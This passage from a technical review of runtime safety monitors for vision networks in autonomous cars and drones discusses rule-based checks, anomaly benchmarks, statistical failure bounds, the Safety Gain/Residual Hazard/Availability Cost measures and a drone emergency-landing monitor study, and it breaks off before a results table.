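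Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues later used the logic in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* to compare two detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. Such comparisons can mislead if they only count violations. The cyclist rule, for example, applies only after a detection above 0.7, so a detector that never gives a cyclist more than 0.6 never violates it. A team that ranks detectors by violations should also report how often each rule applied.

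Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the human labels in public driving datasets as if they were a detector's output, checked them against the team's rules, and found inconsistent labels.

### A camera and a lidar in nuScenes

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) take a less formal approach in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a short program that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number above zero if something seems wrong. Developers write it in an ordinary programming language, without temporal logic.

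Kang and colleagues' main assertion for nuScenes compares two detectors, one that uses camera images and one that uses lidar. It projects the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the image and checks whether they agree with the camera detector's boxes. The program takes 28 lines, including helper functions. The simplified version they print counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. It would therefore flag a car that the camera detector missed, but not a nonexistent object that only the camera detector reported.

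Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms and found that 49 of them (98 per cent) pointed to a real error. With a sample this small, the true precision could be as low as 89 per cent, which is still high. A more serious problem is that the camera detector was very poor on this data, with a mean average precision (a standard detector score from 0 to 100) of 10.6. When a detector misses most cars, nearly any alarm about a missed car will be right. The same assertion would probably have lower precision with a good detector, because there would be fewer errors to find.

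They did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many of the detectors' errors the assertion missed.

Kang and colleagues left out their check for flickering objects because they considered two frames a second too slow for it. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres between such frames, and a detector could lose and recover a pedestrian several times in that time. The low frame rate was partly their choice, because the nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second. A flicker check needs no labels, so a team could run it on the unlabelled images in between.

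On video from a fixed street camera, the flicker check had a precision of 96 per cent, again in a sample of 50. The model was highly confident in some of the errors that the assertions found there, at about the 94th percentile of confidence, so a monitor that relies on confidence would have accepted them. The best argument for such checks is probably that they require few resources and find errors that output monitors miss.

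### Traffic rules still need a simulator

Checking a rule about stop signs requires labels for the sign, the lane it controls and the car's position in that lane. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation on checking driving rules with scene graphs, reports that KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo do not label spatial relations between the recording car and other objects. Toledo's rule language can express 76 per cent of the rules in Virginia's driving code, but he tested the monitors in the CARLA simulator, which supplies the position of every object and lane.

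He ran three driving systems on ten routes each and checked nine properties. Three of the properties have an adjustable limit, such as the time allowed for crossing a junction, and he tried three values for each, making 15 versions in all. The monitors found 188 violations out of a possible 450, counting at most one for each combination of system, route and version.

| Driving system | Violations out of 150 |
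|---|---|
| InterFuser | 72 |
| LAV | 65 |
| TCP | 51 |

Some of these violations are plainly dangerous. In 22 of the 30 runs a system broke the rule about stopping at a stop signal, and in 15 one drove into the opposing lane. Other violations depend on the chosen limit. TCP took more than 5 seconds to cross a junction on eight routes, but never more than 10.

The rule against stopping without a reason shows how hard it is to write a fair property. It allows a car to stop if another vehicle is within 7 metres. Toledo examined all 17 violations and found that only nine were unjustifiable. In four of the other eight, the car had stopped for a stationary vehicle more than 7 metres away, and in the remaining four a traffic light was just changing from red. Nearly half of the alarms were therefore false, and better perception would not have prevented them because the monitor already had perfect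 information about the scene.

Toledo also tried to apply the method to recorded data. He computed relations from the three-dimensional boxes in KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, which gave descriptions such as "a vehicle within 25 metres, to the left" for 209,590 images. The distance ranges correspond to braking distances at different speeds. He then tested whether vision-language models could produce these descriptions from the images alone.

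The best model, a version of LLaVA 1.5 that he had trained on this data, reached an F1 score of 0.93. But it received the correct box for every object and took 5.4 seconds per image. Without the boxes, its best score was 0.74, at 4.8 seconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 67 metres in that time. The descriptions also contain no lanes, traffic lights or signs, so, unlike the simulator, they cannot be used to test the stop-sign rule.

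### Objects that belong to no category

All these labels come from a fixed list of categories. Ferreira and colleagues point out, for example, that Cityscapes has no category for a dog on the road. Researchers use separate benchmarks to test whether a monitor detects objects outside the list.

Fishyscapes contains photographs of small objects left on roads, as well as street scenes with unfamiliar objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, in which the unusual object can be anywhere in the image, and an obstacle track about hazards on the road. In both benchmarks people have marked the pixels that belong to unknown objects. The monitor gives every pixel a score for how unusual it is, and two measures summarise how well the scores separate unknown objects from the rest:

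- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages the precision over all possible levels of recall. A perfect monitor gets 100 per cent, and a monitor that guesses gets the share of pixels that are unusual, often only a few per cent.
- FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor finds 95 per cent of the unusual pixels. Lower is better.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AUPR of 92.83 and an FPR95 of 2.89 for its method on the anomaly track, about the same as the earlier method Maskomaly. On the obstacle track, its AUPR is 4.68 points higher than Maskomaly's. The best method overall in that comparison is RPL+CoroCL, which learns from examples of unusual objects during training (outlier exposure). *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an FPR95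 of 2.3 for its own method on the Fishyscapes images with pasted objects. Both papers propose one of the methods they compare, so an independent test could rank the methods differently.

These scores overstate how well a monitor would work in a car. At an FPR95 of 2.89 per cent, an image with a million ordinary pixels contains 28,900 false alarms on average, enough to fill a square of 170 by 170 pixels. A usable monitor would have to ignore scattered pixels and small patches, and some of those patches will be real obstacles.

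Counting pixels also gives large objects more weight. If the test images contain a sofa of 99,000 pixels and a brick of 1,000, a monitor that finds the whole sofa but misses the brick has found 99 per cent of the unusual pixels and only half of the objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores detection object by object, and a team interested in collisions should look at those scores first.

Outlier exposure clearly works on these benchmarks, but the objects used in training may resemble those in the test. A monitor trained on pasted animals and furniture may do less well on a fallen power line. Results from methods without outlier exposure probably give developers a more conservative estimate of performance on objects they didn't anticipate.

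### The same road, for a car and for a drone

Driving benchmarks are built around the needs of a car, which are almost the opposite of a landing drone's. A car belongs on the road, which is the worst place for a drone to land.

| | Car in traffic | Drone in an emergency landing |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent error | Missing a person or obstacle on the road | Labelling a road as grass |
| Grass labelled as road | The car may leave the road | The drone loses one possible landing site |
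| Time available | Often less than two seconds | Several seconds per site, until the battery reaches its reserve |
| Fallback | Brake, or hand over to a driver | Try another site, and finally open the parachute |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision | Time and battery, and in the end a landing on unchecked ground |

The time a monitor has to decide depends on the vehicle's speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres per hour needs two seconds and 14 metres to stop, so a monitor that takes an extra second to decide doubles that distance. The drone can hover and look again. A monitor that runs the network many times on each image may therefore be reasonable for the drone but too slow for the car.

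The two vehicles also need different measurements from the same kind of network, and an overall intersection-over-union score provides neither. The drone's developers should measure the share of road pixels that the network finds, even if it labels much of the grass as road. The car's developers should measure how well the network detects small objects on the road, which hardly affect an average over all pixels.

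None of the four driving datasets can test the drone's landing rule directly. Their cameras point along the street from about car height, while the drone's camera points down from 120 metres. A network's success at finding roads in KITTI is no evidence that it can find them from the air.

### What recordings cannot show

A team can use a recorded drive to check whether a monitor's alarm was correct and how early it came, but the recording does not change in response to the alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm at second 8, the images from second 9 onwards show what happened without it. To learn whether braking would have prevented or caused a collision, the team needs a simulator or a test track.

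Recordings also contain few accidents. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes total about 5.6 hours, and BDD100K has about 1,100 hours of video. At a hypothetical rate of one crash per 10,000 hours, the expected number of crashes would be 0.0006 in nuScenes and 0.11 in BDD100K. Most of what a monitor catches in such data is therefore harmless, and a team has to argue separately that the monitor would also catch the rare errors that lead to accidents.

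Label errors matter more as networks improve. Kang and colleagues, like Hekmatnejad and colleagues, found mistakes in human labels with their checks. Suppose a detector is wrong about 20 objects in 1,000, and the labels are wrong about 10 others. The detector then appears to make 30 errors, a third of which are labelling mistakes. A monitor that caught all 20 real errors and raised no false alarms would appear to have a recall of 67 per cent. The team would have to inspect the disagreements between the detector and the labels by hand to find out that the monitor had made no mistakes.

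The size of a dataset also limits what a perfect result can prove. Suppose a monitor fails with probability $p$ in each case and the cases are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

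After 300 cases without a failure, a team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, the team needs three million cases without a failure. One failure in $n$ cases raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

When estimating how often a monitor misses an error, $n$ is the number of cases in which the network made an error. Suppose a network errs in 60 of 1,000 independent scenes and the monitor catches all 60. The bound on the monitor's miss rate is then 3/60, or 5 per cent. Using all 1,000 scenes as $n$ would wrongly give 0.3 per cent.

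Counting frames as cases is a more common mistake. nuScenes has about 40,000 labelled frames, 40 in each scene. If they were independent, a test with no failures would put the failure rate below 0.0075 per cent. But frames half a second apart usually show the same pedestrian in the same light, so the second frame adds little evidence. If all 40 frames in a scene always succeed or fail together, there are only 1,000 independent cases and the bound is 0.3 per cent, which is 40 times higher.

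Real recordings lie somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates the effective number of cases as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per scene and $r$ is the correlation between failures in the same scene. With 40 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 40,000 frames are worth about 1,950 independent cases, and the bound is roughly 0.15 per cent. A team that sees no failures cannot estimate $r$ from its own results, so the safer choice is to count scenes. Even scenes are not fully independent if the same car recorded them on the same streets in the same week.

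## How should a monitor's benefit be measured?

A monitor can catch most of a network's errors and still prevent few accidents, because many errors are harmless and the vehicle's reaction to an alarm can itself cause harm. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore compare what happens to the vehicle with and without the monitor. They define three measures. Safety Gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost (AC) is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

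### Three differences between returns

The definitions start from two scores for every moment of a drive or flight. The safety reward $r^{S}(z)$ is high when the vehicle and its surroundings are in a safe state $z$, and very low if, for example, the car has hit a pedestrian. The mission reward $r^{M}(z)$ measures progress with the task. A network's answer for the image $x_t$ can affect everything that happens afterwards, so the safety return and the mission return add up the rewards from the next step to the end of the episode, $T$:

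$$R^{S}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{S}(z_k)\qquad\qquad R^{M}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{M}(z_k)$$

The returns depend on which system is in charge. Let $f$ be the network alone, $(f,m)$ the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ an imaginary network that is always right. Averaged over $n$ test images, the three measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
SG&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i)-R^{S}_{f}(x_i)\Big)\\
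RH&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R^{S}_{f^*}(x_i)-R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i)\Big)\\
AC&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R^{M}_{f}(x_i)-R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x_i)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the average safety return is 0.4 for the network alone, 0.8 with the monitor and 1 for a perfect network. Then SG is 0.4 and RH is 0.2. If the monitor lowers the average mission return from 0.9 to 0.7, AC is 0.2.

When SG and RH are added, the return of the monitored system appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

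$$SG+RH=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R^{S}_{f^*}(x_i)-R^{S}_{f}(x_i)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored network, which does not depend on the monitor. Two monitors tested on the same network and images therefore have the same total, but can divide it differently between SG and RH. If SG is negative, the monitor has made the vehicle more dangerous, and RH is larger than the original hazard.

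This total includes only the hazard from perception. If a pedestrian steps out so late that even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, the accident lowers all the safety returns equally and cancels out.

Engineers estimate the returns by applying a chosen rule to a labelled dataset, because nobody has the complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings needed to compute them exactly. The dataset has to contain each condition about as often as the vehicle will meet it. If a monitor reduces availability by 80 per cent in fog and 2 per cent otherwise, the average reduction is 41 per cent on a dataset that is half fog, but less than 3 per cent for a car that meets fog on one drive in a hundred.

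### When every error counts the same

The simplest rule gives an image a safety return of 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor rejects its answer, and 1 otherwise. Each true alarm then adds $1/n$ to SG, each miss adds $1/n$ to RH, and each false alarm adds $1/n$ to AC.

The earlier example had 100 images with 20 network errors, of which the monitor caught 16, and 8 false alarms. Its SG is 0.16, its RH 0.04 and its AC 0.08. The familiar rates follow by division:

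$$\text{recall}=\frac{SG}{SG+RH}=\frac{0.16}{0.20}=0.8\qquad\quad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{AC}{1-(SG+RH)}=\frac{0.08}{0.80}=0.1$$

SG depends on the network as well as the monitor. If the network erred on only 2 images in 100 and recall stayed the same, SG would fall to 0.016. A large SG may therefore just mean that the network was poor. Guerin and colleagues also warn that the results hold only for the network and operating conditions of the test.

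When errors have different consequences, a monitor can have high recall and an SG of zero. Suppose 18 of the 20 errors are trees labelled as street lamps, which don't change what the car does, and the other two are missed pedestrians. A monitor that catches 16 of the mislabelled trees and neither missed pedestrian has a recall of 80 per cent, but its SG is zero if only the missed pedestrians lower the safety return.

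An older approach, selective prediction, can also give errors different weights. It measures coverage, the share of images the monitor accepts, and selective risk, the average hazard among the accepted images. If all errors have equal weight, the monitor in the first example has a coverage of 76 per cent and a selective risk of 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent. Guerin and colleagues object that these figures leave out any harm from wrong rejections.

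### Two monitors on CIFAR10

In their first experiment, Guerin and colleagues trained a small CIFAR10 classifier that labelled 79 per cent of the test images correctly. They then changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images and compared two monitors. One checked for unusual activations in the classifier's third layer, and the other checked for them in a separate autoencoder. Both used isolation forests, which measure how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data, and both had a threshold that discarded 30 per cent of the training images.

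The first scoring counts the network's errors. The last two columns follow from the published values.

| Monitor reads | SG | RH | AC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The monitor that reads the classifier rejected 23 per cent of the wrong answers and 23 per cent of the right ones, so it did no better than rejecting 23 per cent of the images at random. Its positive SG is not evidence that it can detect errors, because any monitor that rejects something gets a positive SG under this rule. The autoencoder monitor did better than chance, but it rejected almost half of the right answers.

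The second scoring counts every image with altered brightness as a threat and every original as safe, regardless of the network's output. The first scoring therefore tests out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, and the second tests out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Rejecting an unaltered image that the network gets wrong adds to SG under the first scoring and to AC under the second. Rejecting an altered image that the network gets right adds to AC under the first and to SG under the second.

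The autoencoder monitor again had a much higher SG than the other monitor under the second scoring. Guérin and colleagues use the comparison to show how much the choice of returns affects a monitor's apparent quality. They attribute the autoencoder's higher AC under the first scoring to its lack of information about the classifier's answers. But it also caught more than twice as many of the classifier's errors as the other monitor did, so it had the higher SG under both scorings. The second scoring is still riskier to rely on, for the reasons Guérin and colleagues gave against judging monitors by OOD detection.

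### A pedestrian between parked cars

The second experiment tests the monitor in the CARLA simulator, where a car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when the YOLOv5 detector reports a pedestrian in a fixed region ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if the detector's bounding boxes are inconsistent from frame to frame, for example if one suddenly appears in front of the car.

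Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of 220 frames with twelve kinds of disturbance, including smoke, rain, sun flare and missing pixels. They first scored every frame by whether the detector had missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. Then they scored the drives themselves, giving a safety reward of −1 for a collision and a mission reward of 1 for every frame in which the car was moving.

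| Scoring | SG | RH | AC | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The monitor looks good when scored by frames, because it catches three quarters of the frames with errors and false alarms affect only 6.5 per cent of all frames. When scored by accidents, it prevents half of them but reduces availability by 80 per cent.

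The loss rises so much because the first stop ends the drive. A false alarm in frame 44 affects only that frame under the first scoring, but under the second the drive loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80 per cent of its length.

The check for sudden boxes, which is meant to catch ghost detections, adds to this problem. The car brakes when the check raises an alarm, just as it does for a ghost in the region ahead. The check therefore can't prevent that needless stop, and it can cause others for ghosts elsewhere in the image.

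An SG of 0.075 in 53 simulations corresponds to avoiding four of eight accidents. If the accidents were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share avoided would run from about 16 to 84 per cent. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) criticises single figures such as recall because they give only a partial and indirect picture of the safety risk. SG deserves the same caution when it is based on eight accidents.

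Even the four avoided accidents may not show that the monitor detected danger. With an AC of 0.8, the monitored car moved for at most 44 of the 220 frames on average. It may have avoided some accidents only because a false alarm had already stopped it before the pedestrian appeared. Tossing a coin before each drive and leaving the car parked on heads would also avoid half of the accidents on average, and would lose at most half of the driving. A developer should always compare a monitor with a rule like this that ignores the car's surroundings.

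### What instant braking does to the result

Guerin and colleagues assume that the car stops within one frame, so in their simulation an alarm one frame before the collision counts as preventing it. A real car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, and after such a late alarm it would hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed.

Assuming that the car stops instantly could make SG too high or too low. The assumption also helps the unmonitored car, which avoids the accident even if its detector recognises the pedestrian only at the last moment. With realistic braking, the unmonitored car would have more accidents for the monitor to prevent, but only early alarms would prevent them. The number of collisions despite the monitor would probably rise, and some would happen even with a perfect detector. Those would no longer count towards RH, although they would injure the pedestrian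 just as badly.

The scenario also leaves out the rear-end collisions that needless braking can cause, which a realistic safety return would have to include.

The 80 per cent loss depends largely on the rule that a stop ends the drive. If a false alarm stops the car in frame 20, it loses 200 of the 220 frames, or 91 per cent. If the car could drive on after 30 frames, it would lose only 14 per cent. The published figure is therefore probably too high for a car that can restart by itself, but reasonable for one that has to wait for a person.

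### How a false alarm can reduce safety

In the third experiment, a drone looks for an emergency landing site. The network proposes several zones, and the monitor rejects any in which it finds a road or building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens its parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues took 70 labelled aerial images from the UAVid dataset and added five altered versions of each, for a total of 420. They left out AC because a drone in an emergency no longer has a mission to complete.

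When each candidate zone is scored separately, the monitor has an SG of 0.805 and an RH of 0.195. These averages probably cover only the unsafe zones, which would make 0.805 the monitor's recall. The two values add up to exactly 1, so if the averages covered every zone the network proposed, all of those zones would have to be unsafe.

The second scoring looks at the zone where the drone finally lands. Its safety score is

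$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the zone contains a forbidden pixel}\\ \kappa+(1-\kappa)(1-\bar h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hazard of the zone's pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets the gap between unsafe and acceptable zones. The labels that people drew decide which pixels are forbidden. On this scoring SG is 0.108 and RH is 0.212, so the monitor removes about 34 per cent of the hazard. That is the figure to compare with 80.5 per cent, because the two SG values have different totals behind them.

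Much of the difference comes from false alarms, which the first scoring does not count. With $\kappa=0.5$ and a hazard of 0 for grass and 0.6 for trees, grass scores 1, trees 0.7 and a road 0.

| Network's first choice | Monitor's verdict | Where the drone lands | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, mislabelled as grass | Rejects | Grass | +1 |
| Grass | Accepts | Grass | 0 |
| Grass | Rejects | Trees, the next candidate | −0.3 |
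| Grass, the only candidate | Rejects | Road, under the parachute | −1 |

In the last row, the drone would have been safer without the monitor. How often a monitor may make this mistake depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be its precision, $g$ the average safety gained from a true alarm and $\ell$ the average safety lost through a false one. The monitor improves safety only if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,\ell,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

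If a false alarm does as much harm as a true alarm prevents, more than half of the alarms must be correct for the monitor to reduce harm overall. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm, a precision just above 9 per cent is enough. The monitor of the good network in the earlier example had a precision of 14 per cent, so it would reduce harm in this second case. It would not if a false alarm did a fifth as much harm, because the required precision would then be about 17 per cent.

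Even a perfect monitor could leave RH above zero in the drone test, because it can only reject the network's proposals. If the network labels the only lawn as road, it never proposes the lawn, and the monitor cannot add it. A developer can measure this part of the hazard by rerunning the test with a perfect monitor that uses the human labels. Only a better network or fallback can reduce the hazard that remains.

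### Who sets the returns

Guerin and colleagues leave the mission reward to the system's designers and derive the safety reward from the system's safety analysis. For a car that reads road signs, for example, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. A team that tests only the classifier has no basis for quantifying that difference.

A safety analysis doesn't determine every number in a score either. The landing score puts roads and buildings in the same forbidden group, so both score 0. The 2021 hazard analysis for the same kind of drone rated an accident on a road 5 and a collision with a building 3. A monitor that steers the drone from a busy road to a roof would get no credit, although by those ratings it might have saved several lives.

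Choosing $\kappa$ also requires judgement. With $\kappa$ close to 1, all acceptable zones score nearly the same, so a false alarm that sends the drone from grass into trees barely lowers the score. An acceptable zone with the highest hazard scores no better than a road if $\kappa=0$.

The three measures also don't show how much availability a given gain in safety is worth. The autoencoder monitor on CIFAR10 had both the higher SG and the higher AC, so someone has to decide whether the added safety justifies the lost availability. The team should fix the returns and the acceptable loss of availability before the test, since afterwards it could choose values that favour its own monitor. Those who accept the risk on the public's behalf, such as an aviation authority, have good reason to ask for these numbers along with the results.

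### Testing the component or the whole system

Component-level evaluation scores the monitor's verdicts on recorded or altered images. System-level evaluation runs the vehicle and scores what happens to it. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. The car and drone experiments are consistent with this, since the monitor looked better at the component level in both.

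Stocco and colleagues, whose work is also in that survey, replayed the same simulated drives with and without a monitor. They counted the dangerous misbehaviour the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Cofer and colleagues simulated a taxiing aircraft, and their monitoring system prevented every case in which the network would have steered it off the runway. The gap between component and system results can therefore be small when the fallback suits the task, as it does here because an aircraft that is taxiing slowly can usually stop.

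Simulators are limited too, because real roads and cameras produce faults that nobody programmed. System-level tests also yield few cases, as the eight accidents show, while a component test can cover thousands of images. It is therefore sensible to use component tests first to discard monitors that do no better than chance, and then test the rest in simulation. The next step is to establish, well enough for certification, how perception errors affect the safety of the entire system. Ferreira and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

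### Cost and time in recent evaluations

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used the three measures to test a learned monitor based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It used them in preference to accuracy, recall and precision, which treat every perception error as equally hazardous. Its AC is the availability of the perception component lost to unnecessary interventions, whereas AC in the CARLA test is lost driving time, so the two are not comparable.

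*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports an AC of about 0.3 for several monitors combined on runway images, and this figure needs the same care. It applies to single images, so what it means for a vehicle depends on how the vehicle uses them. For example, a monitor might wrongly reject 30 per cent of images, independently of each other, when the vehicle takes ten. If one rejection is enough to abort the manoeuvre, the vehicle completes it less than 3 per cent of the time, but if one accepted image is enough to continue, the vehicle almost always completes it.

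Researchers still lack a common test for such comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that covers several kinds of autonomous system. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues have since published a benchmark for classifiers in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026).

Computing time affects SG, RH and AC only if the returns take it into account. Ferreira and colleagues list compliance with limits on execution time and hardware as a requirement separate from safety and availability, and say developers should also measure memory use. A simulation can include the delay directly. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the detector misses him, and the monitor flags the first image. Braking takes about 14 metres, which leaves about 6 metres, or just over 0.4 seconds, for the monitor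 to respond. A monitor that needs 0.3 seconds prevents the collision, and one that needs 0.6 seconds does not. Both would have the same SG if they were scored on the image alone.

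## Does monitoring make a drone's emergency landing safer?

On recorded images, a monitor makes the choice of landing site moderately safer. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) built a landing system to meet the requirements of their 2021 hazard analysis. They scored each chosen site from 0 (no hazard) to 1 (a road, car or building in the landing zone). Choosing the site with a segmentation network lowered the average score by 0.502 compared with opening a parachute on the spot. Adding a monitor that took about two seconds lowered it by another 0.144.

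### From an image to a ranked list of sites

The drone takes a 4K image from a height of about 50 metres, with the camera tilted at 45 degrees. The system then works through five steps:

1. It shrinks the image to 1,024 by 576 pixels, because the segmentation network, MSDnet, needs about a minute for the full-size image.
2. The network labels every pixel as building, road, parked car, moving car, tree, low vegetation, human or background.
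3. The system discards every pixel that is too close to a road, car or building. Buildings are forbidden because the system cannot distinguish a roof from a façade, and a drone that hits a façade may lose control.
4. It groups the remaining pixels into regions and picks a few sites from each.
5. It ranks these sites by hazard.

Step 3 needs a safety radius in pixels. If $R$ is the radius on the ground, $\delta$ the width of ground that one pixel covers and $\beta$ a safety coefficient, the radius in pixels is

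$$\hat R=\frac{\beta R}{\delta}=\frac{1.7\times 2}{0.05}=68$$

for a radius of 2 metres and pixels of 5 centimetres. The coefficient of 1.7 preserves the 2 metres even with errors of up to 20 per cent in the drone's height and camera angle. Since the camera is tilted, pixels near the top of the image cover more ground. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the same radius is only 23 pixels. The system therefore divides the image into ten horizontal stripes with one pixel size each, and ignores the top two, which show sky or ground out of reach.

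To save time, the system checks a square around each pixel instead of a circle. The paper gives the side of this square as $\hat R$, which would leave only 34 pixels, or 1.7 metres, on each side of the centre. A reimplementation should use a side of $2\hat R$, or 136 pixels.

Step 3 can leave tens of thousands of pixels, most of them next to each other. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN joins connected pixels into regions, and a second algorithm, k-means, spreads sites across each region in proportion to its size, with at least one site per region. With a target of ten sites and regions of 6,000, 3,000 and 100 pixels, the system picks seven, three and one, or eleven in total. A small lawn therefore stays on the list along with a large field, which is useful if the network has mislabelled the entire field.

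The ranking combines what is in the site with how far it is from danger. With the published settings, the hazard of a site $c$ is

$$\mathcal H(c)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal H_s(c)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal H_d(c),\qquad \mathcal H_s(c)=\tfrac13\sum_l m_l s_l,\qquad \mathcal H_d(c)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{6-d}{4}\Big)$$

where $m_l$ is the share of the site's pixels with label $l$, and $d$ is the distance in metres from its centre to the nearest forbidden pixel. The scores $s_l$ are 3 for trees, which may hide something underneath, 2 for background, 1 for humans and 0 for low vegetation.

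Suppose a site is 80 per cent grass and 20 per cent trees, and the nearest road is 4 metres away. Then $\mathcal H_s$ is 0.2, $\mathcal H_d$ is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.35. A site that is all trees but far from any road has a hazard of 0.5, while an all-grass site 3.5 metres from a road has a hazard of about 0.31 and ranks as the safest of the three. This ranking is questionable for a drone that must avoid roads above all else, and a larger weight on distance would change it.

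The ranking also does little to avoid people. A site completely covered by people has an $\mathcal H_s$ of one third, compared with 1 for trees. Guerin and colleagues accept this because the drone lands by parachute.

### Three ways to check a site

Guerin and colleagues ran steps 3 to 5 on the labels people had drawn for the training images and found no errors. The remaining danger is a wrong label from the network, so they tested three ways to detect one.

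**Re-examination at full resolution** runs the same network on the part of the original image around the site. The monitor rejects the site if it finds a road, car or building there. Each pixel of the small image stands for about 14 pixels of the original, so this check can reveal a narrow path or a partly hidden car. The check cannot correct anything the network learned wrongly, because the network is the same.

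The class hierarchy handles pixels where the network's output is split between labels. The monitor takes every label with a softmax value above 0.25 and assigns the pixel to the smallest group that contains them all. Tree and human both belong to the "safe" group, so a pixel with 0.6 for tree and 0.3 for human counts as safe. Tree and road share only the group "any", so a pixel with 0.6 for tree and 0.3 for road counts as "any", and the monitor rejects the site even though tree is the more likely label.

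Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times on the full-resolution patch. The monitor scores each label by adding three standard deviations to its average softmax value over the ten runs. If a pixel's grass label averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03, it scores 0.69. If the same pixel's road label averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.12, it scores 0.71, so the monitor labels the pixel as road and rejects the site.

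This rule is not always cautious, because it adds the margin to every label. If road has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while grass has 0.42 and 0.10, the scores are 0.70 and 0.72, and the rule changes the pixel's label from road to grass. Adding the margin only to forbidden labels would prevent this. Combining dropout with the hierarchy also prevents it, because both scores are above 0.25 and the pixel counts as "any".

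The monitor checks the sites one at a time, from best-ranked to worst, until it accepts one, and the drone flies there. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone can only use its parachute.

### Results on 70 images

The test used the 70 validation images of UAVid, which come from different videos than the 200 training images. Guerin and colleagues also altered the images in five ways: changed brightness, fog, motion blur, shifted pixels and "pixel trap", a simulated sensor defect.

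Hazard in this test is computed from the human labels. A site with any forbidden pixel scores 1, and any other site scores half its true $\mathcal H_s$, so at most 0.5. The monitor's benefit is the difference in hazard between the site chosen with it and the site chosen without it. The printed formulas subtract the hazard without the monitor from the hazard with it, so a move from a road to grass would count as −1. The published values, however, are positive for improvements, and the tables below give them as hazard reductions.

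Here are the results on unaltered images. Recall refers to unsafe sites and the false-alarm rate to safe ones.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Hazard reduction | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | 0.816 | 0.105 | 0.144 | 2.12 s |
| Re-examination and hierarchy | 0.896 | 0.187 | 0.122 | 2.46 s |
| Re-examination and dropout | 0.816 | 0.107 | 0.148 | 34.53 s |
| All three | 0.912 | 0.209 | 0.132 | 36.40 s |

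Dropout added more than 32 seconds and improved the average score by only 0.004. Over 70 images, that adds up to 0.28, while moving a single landing off a forbidden site changes the score by at least 0.5. Guerin and colleagues suggest that dropout helped so little because MSDnet has only two dropout layers, whereas the theory behind the method assumes one after every layer, so the result is evidence only against using dropout with this network. The delay would be a problem with any network, because the drone has to stay in the air while the monitor runs.

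The hierarchy caught more unsafe sites but lowered the benefit, because it also rejected more safe ones. It helped only on the brightness images, where it raised the reduction from 0.144 to 0.164.

The next table shows how re-examination alone coped with the altered images.

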